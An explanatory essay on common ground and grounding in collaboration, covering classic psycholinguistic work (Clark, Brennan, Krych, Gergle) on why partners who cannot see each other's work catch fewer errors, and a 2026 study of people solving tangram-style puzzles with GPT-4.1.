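# Common ground in human-AI collaboration, and what is lost when a partner cannot see what the AI does

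## What common ground is, and how partners use it to check each other

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and know that they share. Philosophers and psychologists developed the concept to explain how people do things together, especially how they converse. Researchers on human-computer interaction later used it to explain why work with a computer so often goes wrong. Two people assembling a shelf rely on common ground when one says "the other bracket" and the other reaches for the right part. If the listener reaches for the wrong part, the speaker sees the misunderstanding at once. An AI agent, which takes actions such as reading files or running commands as well as producing text, often works where its human partner cannot watch.

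*The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) describes a user called Don who wants to copy two files into a public directory for his supervisor. He types "copy report.97 public", and the computer returns only a prompt for the next command. He types "copy budget.97 public" and gets the same response. Don takes the prompts much as he would take an "ok" from a colleague. But he has forgotten to create the directory, and the prompts don't show him that the computer has written the report into a new file named "public" and then overwritten it with the budget.

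Later versions of the DOS operating system stopped before the second copy and displayed the question "Overwrite file: public?" This shows Don, before the copy happens, that the command will destroy something and that "public" is a file. The computer has detected no error, since both commands are legal. Only Don knows what he wanted, so only he can see that the second command won't do it.

### Why it takes more than both partners knowing

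Shared knowledge requires more than both partners knowing the same thing. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) shows this with an example. Ann and Bob read the early edition of the newspaper together and learn that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later sees the correction and the circle in the same copy, but Bob has no way of knowing that she has looked. When she then asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he may think she means *A Day at the Races*, even though they both know about the correction.

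Ann and Bob both know which film is on, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Bob will probably still misunderstand her question, because he thinks she has read only the early edition and will take her to mean *A Day at the Races*. Clark and Marshall fix this by letting Ann see Bob discover that she knows, then create a similar problem one level further up, and they show that this can be done at every level. Mutual knowledge of a fact therefore requires an endless series: Ann knows it, Bob knows it, Ann knows that Bob knows it, Bob knows that Ann knows it, and so on.

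The idea of common ground grew out of puzzles about coordination. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two people who must meet in New York but have not agreed on a place and cannot communicate. Each wants to go where the other will go, so each has to guess what the other expects them to do. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis called what they need common knowledge, and argued that conventions depend on it, including those that make up a language. In 1978, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker used the idea to study everyday conversation, calling it common ground.

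Nobody works through an endless list in the few seconds it takes to say "the movie at the Roxy". Even checking only the first few levels would be a lot of work. The psychologist Herbert Clark, Marshall's co-author, calculates in his encyclopedia entry *Common Ground* (2025) that two people who stop after four levels still have 30 separate propositions to verify, and four people have 340. Evidence from children also gives reason to doubt that people check these levels. Clark and Marshall cite a study in which fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could cope with relations of the form "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows", yet children of six to eight use expressions like "the dog" correctly much of the time. Clark and Marshall admit that this evidence isn't conclusive, since the study required children to talk about such relations, which is harder than acting on them.

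Their own answer is that people look for a certain kind of situation and skip the list. Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each can see the candle and see the other looking at it. Ann assumes that they are looking at the same time, that Bob is paying attention, and that he reasons as she does. From these assumptions and the scene itself she could derive any level of "he knows that I know" she cared to. Because she could, she doesn't have to. Clark and Marshall call such cues copresence, and they distinguish the kinds by how much a person must assume:

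- Physical copresence, as with the candle, is the strongest basis and needs only the weak assumptions above.
- Linguistic copresence arises when one partner mentions a thing in conversation. The speaker must assume in addition that the listener understood the words.
- Community membership lets two doctors take medical vocabulary for granted. Each must assume that both belong to the community and that everybody in it knows the fact in question.

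The weaker the evidence, the more the assumptions have to carry. A person who watches a file change while an AI agent edits it has something close to the candle. A person who reads the sentence "I have updated the file" has only words, and must also assume that the words describe what happened. (Brennan keeps the term common ground for human beings and uses "shared context" for computers, and whether a language model can have common ground at all is in dispute.)

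Clark's 2025 definition refers to what people *believe* they share. The weaker verb matters because a partner can be confident of common ground that doesn't exist. If Ann had never picked up the late edition, she would have kept assuming that she and Bob both expected *A Day at the Races*, even though Bob already knew not to expect it.

### Grounding, step by step

Partners have to update their common ground as they work. They do this through grounding, which means establishing that they understand something said or done well enough for the purpose at hand. The standard account is Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991). In one of their recorded conversations, Alan asks Barbara, with some stumbling, whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers "no" only after he says "yeah".

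In Clark and Brennan's analysis, Alan's words are at first only a presentation, something for Barbara to consider. She may have failed to notice it, noticed it without hearing it properly, heard it without understanding it, or understood it. Alan cannot tell which until she gives him evidence. Her "have a car?" is evidence that she heard the last phrase but has not yet understood it, so they clear that up in what Clark and Brennan call the acceptance phase. Acceptance is complete, and Alan has succeeded in asking his question, only when Barbara starts on a fitting answer and he takes it as a sign that she understood.

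Clark and Brennan argue that people ordinarily look for positive evidence that they have been understood. A speaker who looked only for negative evidence, meaning signs of trouble, would often accept things with little justification. Don made this mistake when the machine showed no sign of a problem or of what it had done. Positive evidence varies in strength. A nod or an "uh huh" takes little effort, and it shows only that the listener *thinks* he has understood. A relevant next turn is stronger evidence. Clark and Brennan borrow an example from the Marx Brothers, in which Groucho says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico asks where he should meet him. If Chico had simply nodded, Groucho would have carried on without noticing the misunderstanding. Repeating the words back is stronger still. In calls to British directory enquiries that Clark and a colleague studied, customers repeated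 over 70 percent of the telephone numbers they received.

Actions can also serve as evidence, and are often better evidence than speech. *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) includes a conversation from a puzzle task in which the instructor cannot see the partner's screen. The partner says "I got it", which could mean that he has understood the description or picked up the piece, and the instructor keeps describing the piece until he says it again. With a shared view, the partner moves the piece without speaking, and the instructor goes straight on to describing where it belongs.

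How much evidence of understanding partners need depends on the stakes. Clark and Brennan call the required degree of understanding the grounding criterion. In another of Brennan's examples, Don emails a friend to suggest lunch at a restaurant. If he hates being stood up in public, he will want a firm reply before he sets out, but if he plans to sit at the bar anyway, a less certain answer will do. Partners may also hold different criteria for the same exchange. For example, a father may keep testing whether his five-year-old has understood an instruction long after the boy is satisfied.

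Partners try to meet the criterion, but they also prefer to save effort. Speakers are in a hurry, make slips, and often do not know what their listener knows, so they do not always craft utterances that are easy to understand, as an older view assumed. Instead, they say something provisional and let the listener help. In one experiment, a speaker tried "the person ice skating that has two arms?" with a rising tone, which invited the partner to confirm the description or offer a better one. Clark and Brennan adopt the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that partners try to minimise the total work the two of them spend on reaching understanding.

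The principle explains why people check often when checking takes almost no effort, and also why they stop. Brennan discusses a voice interface that repeats every command back to its user. The echo protects well against misheard commands but becomes tiresome once recognition is reliable, and she suggests that designers let the system stop echoing when the user has had nothing to correct. She would also consider how much harm a misunderstanding could do, and she prefers that the system request confirmation before carrying out a destructive command. A good record is a reason to check less, but fewer checks leave less evidence for noticing the next error.

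### What the medium lets through

How much effort a check takes depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight features that a medium may have. The table lists them and applies them to a case that Clark and Brennan did not have in 1991, in which a person types requests to an AI agent and sees its messages but not its work.

| Feature | What it means | Face to face | Typing to an AI that works out of sight |
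|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Partners share surroundings and can see what the other is doing and looking at | Yes | No |
| Visibility | Partners can see each other | Yes | No |
| Audibility | Partners hear each other, with timing and intonation | Yes | No |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives roughly as the partner produces it | Yes | For messages, roughly; for the work, no |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | Usually no |
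| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewability | Earlier messages remain available | No | For messages, yes; for the work, only if a record exists |
| Revisability | The sender can revise a message privately before sending it | No | Yes |

Of the seven media that Clark and Brennan compare, typing to an AI is most like a keyboard conference between two terminals, which has only cotemporality, sequentiality and reviewability. The person can reread the exchange, which nobody can do with speech. For catching errors, the most important missing feature is copresence. Visibility would not make up for it, since people on a video call may see each other's faces but not what the other is working on.

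A missing feature changes how much effort each grounding technique takes. Clark and Brennan list eleven kinds of burden, which they call costs. The speaker has to formulate and produce an utterance, and the addressee has to receive and understand it. The other seven affect both: starting up, delays, poor timing, changing speakers, displaying things, faults and repairs. People trade these costs off against one another, as Clark and Brennan illustrate with an experiment in which tutors explained how to assemble a pump. Over the telephone, a tutor would mention a little blue cap, wait for a "yep", and only then say where to put it. At a keyboard, where changing turns takes more effort, tutors named the part and gave the instruction in a single message. Clark and Brennan expect more misunderstandings at the keyboard, and repairs that take more work.

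The same trade-off is much more pronounced with an AI agent, because a single typed request can set off many actions before the person's next turn. Clark and Brennan point out that when an email gets no answer, the sender cannot tell whether the other person missed it, ignored it or failed to understand it. Someone waiting on an agent that displays nothing is in much the same position.

### The state of the task and the state of the partner

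Seeing a partner's work shows how far the job has got, which is useful apart from any help it gives to conversation. It supports situation awareness, an accurate picture of the current state of the task and where it is heading. Mica Endsley set out the theory of situation awareness in 1995. Gergle and colleagues illustrate it with a scrub nurse who notices that the surgeon has nicked an artery and has the sutures ready before anyone asks. The nurse can tell what the next step will be without learning anything about what the surgeon understood.

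Grounding, which tracks the partner's understanding, is easy to confuse with situation awareness, which tracks the state of the task, because a single glance can serve both. Gergle and colleagues describe a teacher looking over a student's shoulder. She is using situation awareness when she sees that the student has finished the first stage of a problem and gives the instructions for the second. She is grounding when she sees from the calculations that the student has misunderstood something she said and rephrases it.

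A person can see the state of a task without seeing how their partner interpreted the request. Don could have listed the contents of the directory after each command, as experienced users learned to do, and the listing would have shown him the state of the task. A reply that named the target as a file would have shown him how the computer had interpreted his command. Someone who inspects only an AI agent's finished product is like Don with only the listing. They may see that the result is wrong but not see the misreading that caused it, and the same misreading can then spoil the next request.

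The overlap also creates a problem for experiments. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a paper in the journal *Discourse Processes*, argues that a study can claim an effect of common ground only if it holds the information itself constant and varies whether the partners hold it in common. Adding a shared view does not meet this condition by itself, because it gives one partner new information about the task while also creating common ground. If a pair does better with a shared view, either change could explain the improvement.

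### How likely a check is to work

An error gets corrected only if evidence of it reaches the partner, the partner notices that evidence, and the partners repair the error. Brennan's examples show how each step can fail. The bare prompt gave Don no evidence. "Overwrite file: public?" would have given him evidence, but he might have typed "yes" out of habit, as people do with frequent warnings. A voice interface user who says "read email messages" and hears "I heard you say Delete email messages" will surely notice the error, but may not manage to interrupt before the messages are deleted.

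The catch rate, *c*, is the probability that a wrong move gets caught and repaired. It is the product of three probabilities: that evidence of the error reaches the partner, that the partner notices the evidence if it arrives, and that a repair succeeds once the partner has noticed. *c* therefore cannot exceed the smallest of the three. If only a quarter of errors leave any trace the partner can see, *c* is at most 0.25, however alert the partner is.

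An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a task consists of four moves and that each is wrong with probability 0.1. A move stays wrong only if it starts out wrong and the check misses it, which happens with probability 0.1(1 − *c*). The finished task is right if all four moves are, so

P(task right) = (1 − 0.1(1 − *c*))⁴

With no checking, *c* = 0 and the task comes out right with probability 0.66. Suppose a partner notices four out of five visible errors and repairs every one she notices. If she relies on spoken reports that reveal a quarter of the wrong moves, her catch rate is 0.25 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, and the probability rises to 0.72. Even if she noticed every error in those reports, it would rise only to 0.73. If she can see every move instead, *c* rises to 0.8 and the probability to 0.92. With these numbers, nearly all of the gain comes from letting her see more of the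 moves.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the catch rate is the same for every move, and that a check never turns a right move into a wrong one. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If the four moves are either all right or all wrong, depending on whether the plan was misread, the unchecked task comes out right 90 percent of the time, because there is only one chance to go wrong. One error can also cause others, and Clark and Brennan remark that faults in conversation tend to snowball. Catching an error early then prevents later ones too. The formula leaves out this benefit because it measures only the chance that the finished task is free of errors, not how many errors it contains.

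## Two people building together when one cannot see the other's work

In the invented four-move example, a partner who relied on spoken reports caught few errors because the reports revealed only a quarter of them. Real partners can also ask questions, repeat an instruction back, and refuse to go on until they are satisfied. Psychologists have measured how much this makes up for not seeing the work by giving pairs of people something simple to build and hiding the work from one of them.

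### Lego models behind a barrier

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, sat pairs of Stanford students who did not know each other at opposite ends of a two-metre table. One student, the director, had a finished model of six to eight large Lego blocks that the other, the builder, could not see. The models did not look like bridges, animals or anything else with an obvious name. The builder had to make an exact copy from dozens of loose blocks, and the two could talk as much as they needed. When they said they were done, the experimenter checked the copy, showed them any mistakes and brought the next model. Each pair built ten.

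For 14 of the 28 pairs, a low barrier across the table hid the builder's hands and blocks from the director. The other 14 directors could watch the builder assemble the copy. A separate, higher barrier hid the partners' faces from each other for half of the models.

Pairs took 90 seconds per model on average when the director could see the blocks and 194 seconds when she could not. (In a later comparison, Clark and Krych put the second figure at 183 seconds.) Pairs with a hidden workspace also used about twice as many words, 450 against 213. Both groups made almost no errors. Only 12 of the 280 finished models had a mistake, each with one block out of place. Five were from pairs with a visible workspace and seven from pairs with a hidden one. Twelve errors are too few to rule out a difference of a few percentage points between the two groups, but accuracy showed no difference comparable to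 the doubling of the time.

Hiding the faces made no measurable difference. Pairs were 8 seconds faster when they could see each other's faces, which could easily be chance.

Two exchanges about the same block show why building took longer when one partner could not see the other's work. Doris, who can see what Betty is doing, tells her to take a short blue block. Once Doris sees her pick one up, she tells her to put it at the end of the yellow, close to the green. Betty does so, having said nothing throughout, and Doris goes on to the next block. David cannot see what Ben is doing. He tells Ben to take a blue block, and Ben says "M-hm". David describes the yellow blocks it should go on, Ben asks if those are the ones closest to the green, and David says they are. Ben then mentions that the green is still not attached, and they move on only after David confirms that too.

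Clark and Krych timed one of the ten models in more detail, separating the time it took to get each block into the right place from the time the pair then spent checking it. Checking took 5 percent of the total when the director could see the builder's work and 21 percent when she could not. An earlier short report of the same experiment, Krych and Clark (1997), in *Coordinating Hands, Eyes, and Voice*, gives averages of 10 seconds to place a block and 1 second to check it with a view, and 17 and 5 seconds without one. Checking took eleven times as long without a view in the later paper and five times as long in the earlier one, but in both, about a third of the extra time went on checking blocks that were already in the right place and the rest on getting them there. A director who cannot see the work therefore needs more confirmations and also finds it harder to give instructions, because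 she cannot adjust them to what the builder is doing.

### Asking with a block

Clark and Krych went through video of eight pairs with a visible workspace, frame by frame, to find out what the directors were seeing. They counted 332 moments when a builder stopped moving his hands. Two thirds of these were gestures that served only to communicate.

The builders' most common gesture was what Clark and Krych call poising. The builder holds the block just above the spot where he thinks it belongs, without attaching it, to ask whether it goes there. Builders also held up a block, or pushed the half-built model forward, to ask whether they had the right one. They hardly ever pointed with a finger. Directors treated nearly all of these gestures as questions and answered them, sometimes with "yes" or "no" and sometimes by going on to the next instruction.

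In one case, Susan tells Tess that a block should cover only the last two of something. Tess holds the block in position, and Susan says "Not those two". Tess keeps moving it until, on the fourth attempt, Susan says "yes those two". This takes about four seconds. On the telephone, Susan would have had to describe which two she meant, and Tess would have had to describe which two she had chosen.

These exchanges depend on timing. Directors generally had to answer within a second, and did, because a builder who got no answer would start to suspect that the block was in the wrong place. At least 44 times, a director broke off mid-sentence to respond to something the builder had just done. One builder, Ted, held a block over one spot and was already moving it to another when his director began to say "yeah". He worked out from the timing that "yeah" referred to the first spot, so he went back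 and attached the block there.

A poised block is a move that the builder has proposed but not yet made. Like the question "Overwrite file: public?" in Brennan's example, it shows the partner what is about to happen before there is a mistake to undo. Builders in the videos poised a block for the first time 73 times and re-poised one 61 times. Some of the re-poises were probably small adjustments rather than corrections of a misunderstanding. Even so, builders often changed their minds about where to place a block before attaching it, and hardly any of their wrong guesses remained in the finished models.

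Seeing a partner's work could also mislead. Helen told Molly to take a green piece directly in front of her. Molly said "m-hm" but did not move. Helen described the piece again, and Molly nodded and said "m-hm" again but still did not pick it up. She reached for it about six seconds later, after the next instruction. Helen had relied on Molly's motionless hands rather than her "m-hm", so she repeated something that Molly seems to have understood the first time.

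Builders whose workspace was hidden never held up or poised blocks for the director. They knew she could not see them, so they used words instead.

### Instructions on tape

Clark and Krych also ran a version in which the director and builder could not talk to each other. Ten more directors each recorded instructions for the same ten models, knowing that somebody would build from the recording a week later. They could study each model for as long as they wanted before speaking. Ten builders then worked from the tapes, which they could stop and rewind as often as they liked.

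| | Talking, workspace hidden | Recorded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Models with an error | 5% | 39% |
| Blocks wrong | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Building time per model | 183 s | 245 s |

The directors could not see the work in either arrangement, but when the instructions were on tape, the builders also could not answer. Pairs using a tape were slower and far less accurate than pairs that could talk. Recording the instructions took the directors another 274 seconds per model. The pairs using a tape also varied much more. One got all ten models wrong, and the most accurate did only as well as the least accurate pair that could talk.

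Clark and Krych gave the worst set of tapes to a second builder, who got nine of the ten models wrong. That is a single test, but it suggests that the instructions were mainly at fault, rather than the person following them. The director presumably thought she had been clear, and in a conversation she would have learned otherwise from the builder's first puzzled question.

The experimenter also showed the talking pairs their mistakes after every model, whereas a director with a tape recorder never learned of any. This advantage probably explains little of the gap, because the pairs with a hidden workspace made only seven mistakes in 140 models and so had very little to learn from.

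The directors were improvising aloud, so their 39 percent failure rate need not apply to all one-way instructions. Clark and Krych point out that reporters and novelists get no immediate feedback either, yet readers seem to understand them, because these writers are trained to write and revise in a way that heads off misunderstandings. Someone who types a long request to an AI agent that won't ask questions as it works is in a similar position to the director with the tape recorder. They can redraft the request, which the directors did not do, but they still have to guess which phrase will be misunderstood.

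### Listeners nobody is talking to

The builders with tapes listened to someone who wasn't speaking to anyone in the room. A listener can also fail to follow a live conversation that the people in it follow well. Schober and Clark tested this in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989). A director told a partner how to arrange the same twelve tangrams, abstract figures made from simple geometric shapes, in each of several rounds. A third person overheard the conversation and tried to arrange the same figures. The overhearer heard the same words as the partner, so any difference in understanding had to come from something other than the words.

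Overhearers made more errors. Clark and Krych attribute this to speakers monitoring only the person they are addressing. The director tries another description when the partner hesitates and moves on when the partner says he has it, whether or not the overhearer has it too. An overhearer who gets lost cannot interrupt to say so, and nobody is trying to find a description that would suit her better.

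An overhearer does not necessarily do better when the speaker later addresses them directly. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), a director arranged tangrams with one partner for six rounds and then with a new partner for six more. By the sixth round, the director and the first partner had short names for the figures. A figure first described as someone who seems to be climbing stairs, with two feet and a diamond on one side, would end up as "stair climber". Rounds that had taken more than five minutes now took about 50 seconds. The experiment varied where the second partner had been during those first six rounds.

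| Where the new partner had been | First round with the director |
|---|---|
| Beside the director, silent, seeing the figures | 70 s |
| In the next room, seeing the figures and hearing everything over video | 128 s |
| In the same room, hearing everything but not seeing the figures | 217 s |
| In another room, doing something else | 196 s |

People who had heard all six rounds without seeing the figures were no faster to work with than people who had heard nothing. Directors used more words per figure with them, 46 compared with 30. Perhaps the directors tried the short names first and then had to explain them, though the word counts alone cannot show this.

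The partners in the table's second row, who watched over video, had seen and heard what the silent companion did, and the director knew it. Surprisingly, their first round still took almost twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that speakers do not normally keep track of what bystanders are picking up, and cannot be sure that a bystander was paying attention. This fits Clark and Marshall's point that two people can both know something without its being common ground. One weakness of the comparison is that the video watchers came from a different university, although all the groups were equally fast in the first six rounds. The video watchers may also have followed the conversation less closely.

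### From faces to bicycles to puzzles

The Lego experiment compared seeing a partner's work with not seeing it. Designers of remote collaboration tools also need to know what happens when people see only part of it, because a camera or shared screen never shows everything a person at the same table would see.

*Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2004) reviews earlier studies. In the 1970s, researchers at British Telecom and in the United States compared pairs who could only hear each other with pairs who met in person or over video. They concluded that seeing did not matter for tasks such as describing objects or giving directions. Their studies dealt mostly with how well the partners could see each other, and much less with how well they could see the objects they were discussing.

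Kraut, Fussell and their colleagues studied views of the work area instead. In a study published in 2000, workers repaired a bicycle with advice from an expert. Pairs were substantially faster side by side than over an audio link. When the worker wore a head-mounted camera that showed the expert the bicycle, the two talked about the parts differently but finished no sooner than with audio alone. The camera slipped on the worker's head, and there were problems with its field of view and with the transmission. In a 2003 study of robot building, pairs did better with video of the workspace than with audio or text, and instructors gave better guidance through a fixed wide-angle camera than through a narrow head-mounted one.

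Some views of the work are useful, but others are almost useless. Working side by side differs from working over video in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell from repair studies which differences matter. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell moved the task onto a computer so they could change one feature at a time.

### Late, rotated and narrow views

In 2013, Gergle and colleagues reported three experiments, all with students, that used a puzzle task. The Helper sees a target made of four square pieces, and the Worker, in another room, has to reproduce it by choosing from eight pieces. They talk over a good audio link. The Worker always sees his whole work area, while the researchers change the Helper's view of it.

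| What the experiment varied | Pairs | The Helper's view of the work area | Mean time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 12 | Live | 51.3 s |
| | | Three seconds late | 69.0 s |
| | | None | 74.6 s |
| Updating | 32 | Live | 50.5 s |
| | | Snapshots sent by the Worker | 72.5 s |
| Orientation | The same 32 | Aligned with the Worker's | 37.1 s |
| | | Rotated | 85.9 s |
| Size | 24 | Full | 54.5 s |
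| | | An area the size of four pieces | 59.1 s |
| | | An area the size of one piece | 67.6 s |
| | | None | 92.4 s |

A three-second delay removed most of the benefit of the view. The delayed view saved less than six seconds compared with no view, and that difference could be chance. This makes sense given how the Lego builders worked. If Sam, Ted's director, had seen the block three seconds late, Ted would already have moved it elsewhere by the time Sam said "yeah." In another study that tested a range of delays, the same researchers found that communication broke down once the delay passed about one second.

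The benefit of a live view also depended on the pieces. Half of the pairs in the delay experiment had plain colours, and the other half had tartan plaids that have no ready name. The plaids took hardly any longer than the plain pieces with a live view, but much longer with no view. The Helper has little to gain from watching when "the red one" identifies a piece. Watching helps far more when she would otherwise have to say something like "two light blue stripes with a royal blue one up the middle", because she can see which piece the Worker has picked up.

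Rotation was meant to interfere with grounding but leave situation awareness intact. Suppose the Helper's picture is rotated 90 degrees clockwise. A piece that the Worker sees to the left of another appears above it to the Helper. Gergle and colleagues rotated the Helper's target by the same amount, so she can still compare the two pictures and tell at once whether the copy is right and what remains to be done. But spatial words no longer mean the same thing to her and the Worker. If she says "put it above", the Worker puts the piece above on his own screen, and she sees it appear on the right.

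Helpers gave instructions differently when their view was rotated. One Helper with an aligned view gave crisp instructions, such as to put a piece on top of the black one, and the pair moved steadily through the puzzle. A Helper with a rotated view told her partner to "circle round back the other way" and then said "keep going" seven times in a row as she watched the piece move. She could not describe where the piece should go, so she guided it until she recognised the right place. This method required live video, and switching from snapshots to live video helped far more when the views were rotated than when they were aligned.

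Narrowing the Helper's view was expected to make the state of the task harder to follow, while still letting the pair agree on what to call each piece. Through a window the size of one piece, the Helper can see which piece the Worker is holding, but not how it relates to the others or whether the Worker has finished with it. Pairs with a small window told each other more about the state of the task, with remarks like "ok, got it" and "ok, done". One Helper asked the Worker to "pan across please" so that she could look over the entire puzzle.

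### How cleanly grounding and awareness come apart

The best evidence for separating grounding from awareness comes from what the pairs said. Coders who did not know the purpose of the study counted spatial phrases, such as "to the left of", and status remarks, such as "ready for the next one?". Gergle and colleagues treated spatial phrases as a sign that grounding was going smoothly and status remarks as a sign that partners were making up for poor awareness. Spatial phrases became less common when the view was rotated, while status remarks stayed about the same; a narrow view made status remarks more common but left spatial phrases about the same. A single general effect of a worse view would not produce this pattern.

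But the separation is less clear than the pattern suggests. For half of the pattern, the coders found no difference, and they checked transcripts of only one puzzle from each block of trials. They could have missed a small rise in status remarks under rotation.

Rotating the target also added a difficulty that has little to do with the view. The Helper's "left" was no longer the Worker's "left", so her instructions would have gone wrong over the telephone too. The 49-second difference between aligned and rotated puzzles measures how much describing space from different angles slows two people down. It does not show how much of a view's usual benefit comes from grounding. A condition with a rotated target and no view might have helped to work this out, but the study did not include one.

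The narrow window has the reverse problem. Gergle and colleagues predicted that widening it would help equally with plain and plaid pieces, because both are equally easy to keep track of, but going from the one-piece window to the four-piece window helped more with the plaids. They concede that the small window may have made it harder to agree on names for *places*, which is a grounding problem, and that even the smallest window gives the Helper some awareness of the task. The second point weakens their tentative suggestion that grounding mattered more than awareness in their task. They base it on the finding that 25 of the 38 seconds saved by a full view came from the step between no view and the one-piece window, which supports it only if that window helped with grounding alone.

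The experiments establish that a view can fail in more than one way. A Helper may see exactly how far the work has got but be unable to say what she wants changed. Or she may understand which piece her partner means but not know what state the puzzle is in. How much each function contributes to an ordinary view remains unsettled. The objection in *Unconfounding Common Ground* applies here too, because every change to the view affected both what the Helper knew and what the partners knew in common.

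### Why the errors stayed low

In the delay experiment, as with the Lego models, pairs without a view got nearly everything right. Error rates on the puzzles differed so little between conditions that Gergle and colleagues analysed only the times.

The grounding criterion helps explain this. The partners themselves decided when a block was settled and when the model was finished. When they lost the view, they kept the same standard and could keep talking until they met it, so they took longer but did not make more errors. With recorded instructions, they could not continue until both were satisfied, and they made many more errors.

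Some of the extra effort in the puzzle experiments came from the Workers, who could always see their own work but said more when the Helper could not see it. This takes less effort for the pair overall, because it is easier for a Worker to say "done" than for a Helper to keep asking. In the experiment with snapshots, Workers pressed the button more often without being told to, about 12 times per puzzle when the views were rotated compared with about 5 times when they were aligned.

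Galati and Brennan (2010) warn against attributing changes like these too readily to consideration for the listener. If both partners see the same things, a speaker who seems to be adapting to her listener may just be saying whatever is easiest for herself. That explanation works less well for the Workers, whose screens showed the same work area whether or not the Helper could see it. The Helper's questions no doubt prompted some of the Workers' additional talk, but a Worker who volunteers "ok, got it" is telling the Helper something the Worker can already see.

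Talking worked this well under favourable conditions. Both partners knew what the director or Helper could not see, so they knew what to put into words. The builder was there the whole time and could be asked about any block. Pairs could also take as long as they needed to be sure. The puzzle pairs were told to be quick, but they had no time limit. With a strict limit, pairs would presumably have made more errors instead of taking more time, but these experiments did not test that.

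The participants were also students who worked for about an hour on tasks lasting one to three minutes, and the Lego pairs were strangers. People who have worked together for years might have less need to see each other's work. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell make a similar point about partners with an efficient, well-practised vocabulary, who can rely more on words. But an unnoticed misunderstanding has more time to spread in a long task, and in the Lego study the experimenter cleared up every error after a few minutes, before the next model began. Gergle and colleagues argue that much real work, such as guiding a remote repair, involves the same steps of identifying an object and then positioning it, but they accept that nobody has shown how far the results generalise.

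The most important favourable condition may be that the director had the finished model and so knew exactly what was right. If Ben accurately described where his blue block was, David could compare the description with the model and notice any mistake, even if Ben did not suspect one. A person who asks for a report, a design or a piece of software often has no finished version to compare with, so a partner may accurately describe a step without either of them recognising an error in it.

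## A person and GPT-4.1 solving the same kind of puzzle

In the Lego study, David could check Ben's work without seeing it because Ben described it accurately and answered his questions, but a language model may not do either. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a study in which people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that accepts images as well as text. The task was closely modelled on the puzzle that Gergle and colleagues gave to pairs of people. As in that study, only some of the Helpers could see the Worker's progress.

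### Twenty-four pieces and a snapshot

The Helper again describes a target of four pieces, but the Worker now chooses from 24 pieces instead of eight, many of which look alike. For example, one pink piece has a clockwise spiral and another has an anticlockwise one. The Helper cannot see the 24 pieces, so if she asks for "the pink spiral" she may not realise that two pieces match.

Forty adults in the UK took part, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Half played the Helper and half played the Worker, with GPT-4.1 in the other role.

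| Helper | Worker | With a shared view | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | GPT-4.1 | 10 people | 10 people |
| GPT-4.1 | Person | 10 people | 10 people |

Each person did a practice puzzle and then four more. These four used the same pieces in new arrangements, so a pair could settle on names early and reuse them. The partners typed all their messages, had up to five minutes per puzzle, and finished a puzzle when both agreed it was solved.

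The shared view was a snapshot of the work area, which the Helper received whenever the Worker sent a message reporting a move. This is a fairly weak kind of view, because human pairs in the earlier experiments were slower with snapshots than with live video, and a snapshot never shows a piece held over a square before the Worker places it. Helpers without the shared view relied only on the Worker's messages.

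Poelitz and colleagues expected that pairs without a view would write more, ask more clarification questions and make more repairs, but still leave some errors uncorrected. They also expected pairs to improve over the four puzzles.

### More errors, but no more words

Pairs copied the target exactly more often with the shared view than without it. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (χ² = 11.57, p < 0.001). The test accounted for the tendency of a pair's results to be similar across its four puzzles. Accuracy did not improve significantly over the four puzzles in either condition.

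The number of words did not differ significantly between the two conditions (U = 186, p = 0.65). U is calculated by pairing every participant in one condition with every participant in the other and counting the pairs in which the first participant used more words. With twenty people in each condition, there are 400 pairs, so U would be around 200 if the view made no difference, and 186 is close to that.

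Clarifications and repairs were *less* common without the view, both in GPT-4.1's messages as Worker and in those of the people helping it. In most messages in these conversations, the sender accepted the previous message and moved on.

Without a view, pairs of people solving this kind of puzzle in Gergle and colleagues' delay experiment took 75 seconds per puzzle instead of 51, but made hardly any more errors. A person and GPT-4.1 made more errors without the view, and they did not talk more to make up for it.

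The two studies differ in other ways, though. The human pairs spoke and had no time limit, while the pairs with GPT-4.1 typed and had five minutes. Typing makes each extra question more work, and a time limit gives people a reason to stop asking. Poelitz and colleagues also counted words instead of seconds, because solving time depended partly on how quickly the model responded. Their results therefore don't rule out that the pairs without a view also took longer.

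The study lacked the obvious control, two people typing to each other in the same web application, so it cannot show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the AI and how much from typing against the clock. Gergle, Millen and colleagues had one person explain a simple puzzle to another through a chat window, but they wanted to know how much of the earlier conversation the window should display.

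### "Is that right?"

A possible reason the pairs did not make up for the missing view appears in the conversation logs. In one, GPT-4.1 is the Helper and cannot see the board. It has just told the human Worker to place a beige piece with a criss-cross pattern next to the pink spiral, and the Worker asks, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 begins its reply with "I can't see your current progress" and goes straight on to the next piece.

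The reply is true but does not help. GPT-4.1 could have asked the Worker to describe the piece he had placed and compared the answer with the target, which it could see. The Worker had offered to check, but the pair moved on without checking anything. Poelitz and colleagues think people stopped asking for clarification partly because GPT-4.1 so often failed to build on their questions.

Human Workers also told GPT-4.1 little about their moves, typically reporting one with just "ok done". That is even less informative than "I got it", a reply that led human instructors to keep describing a piece until they were sure. GPT-4.1 accepted such reports without trying to verify them.

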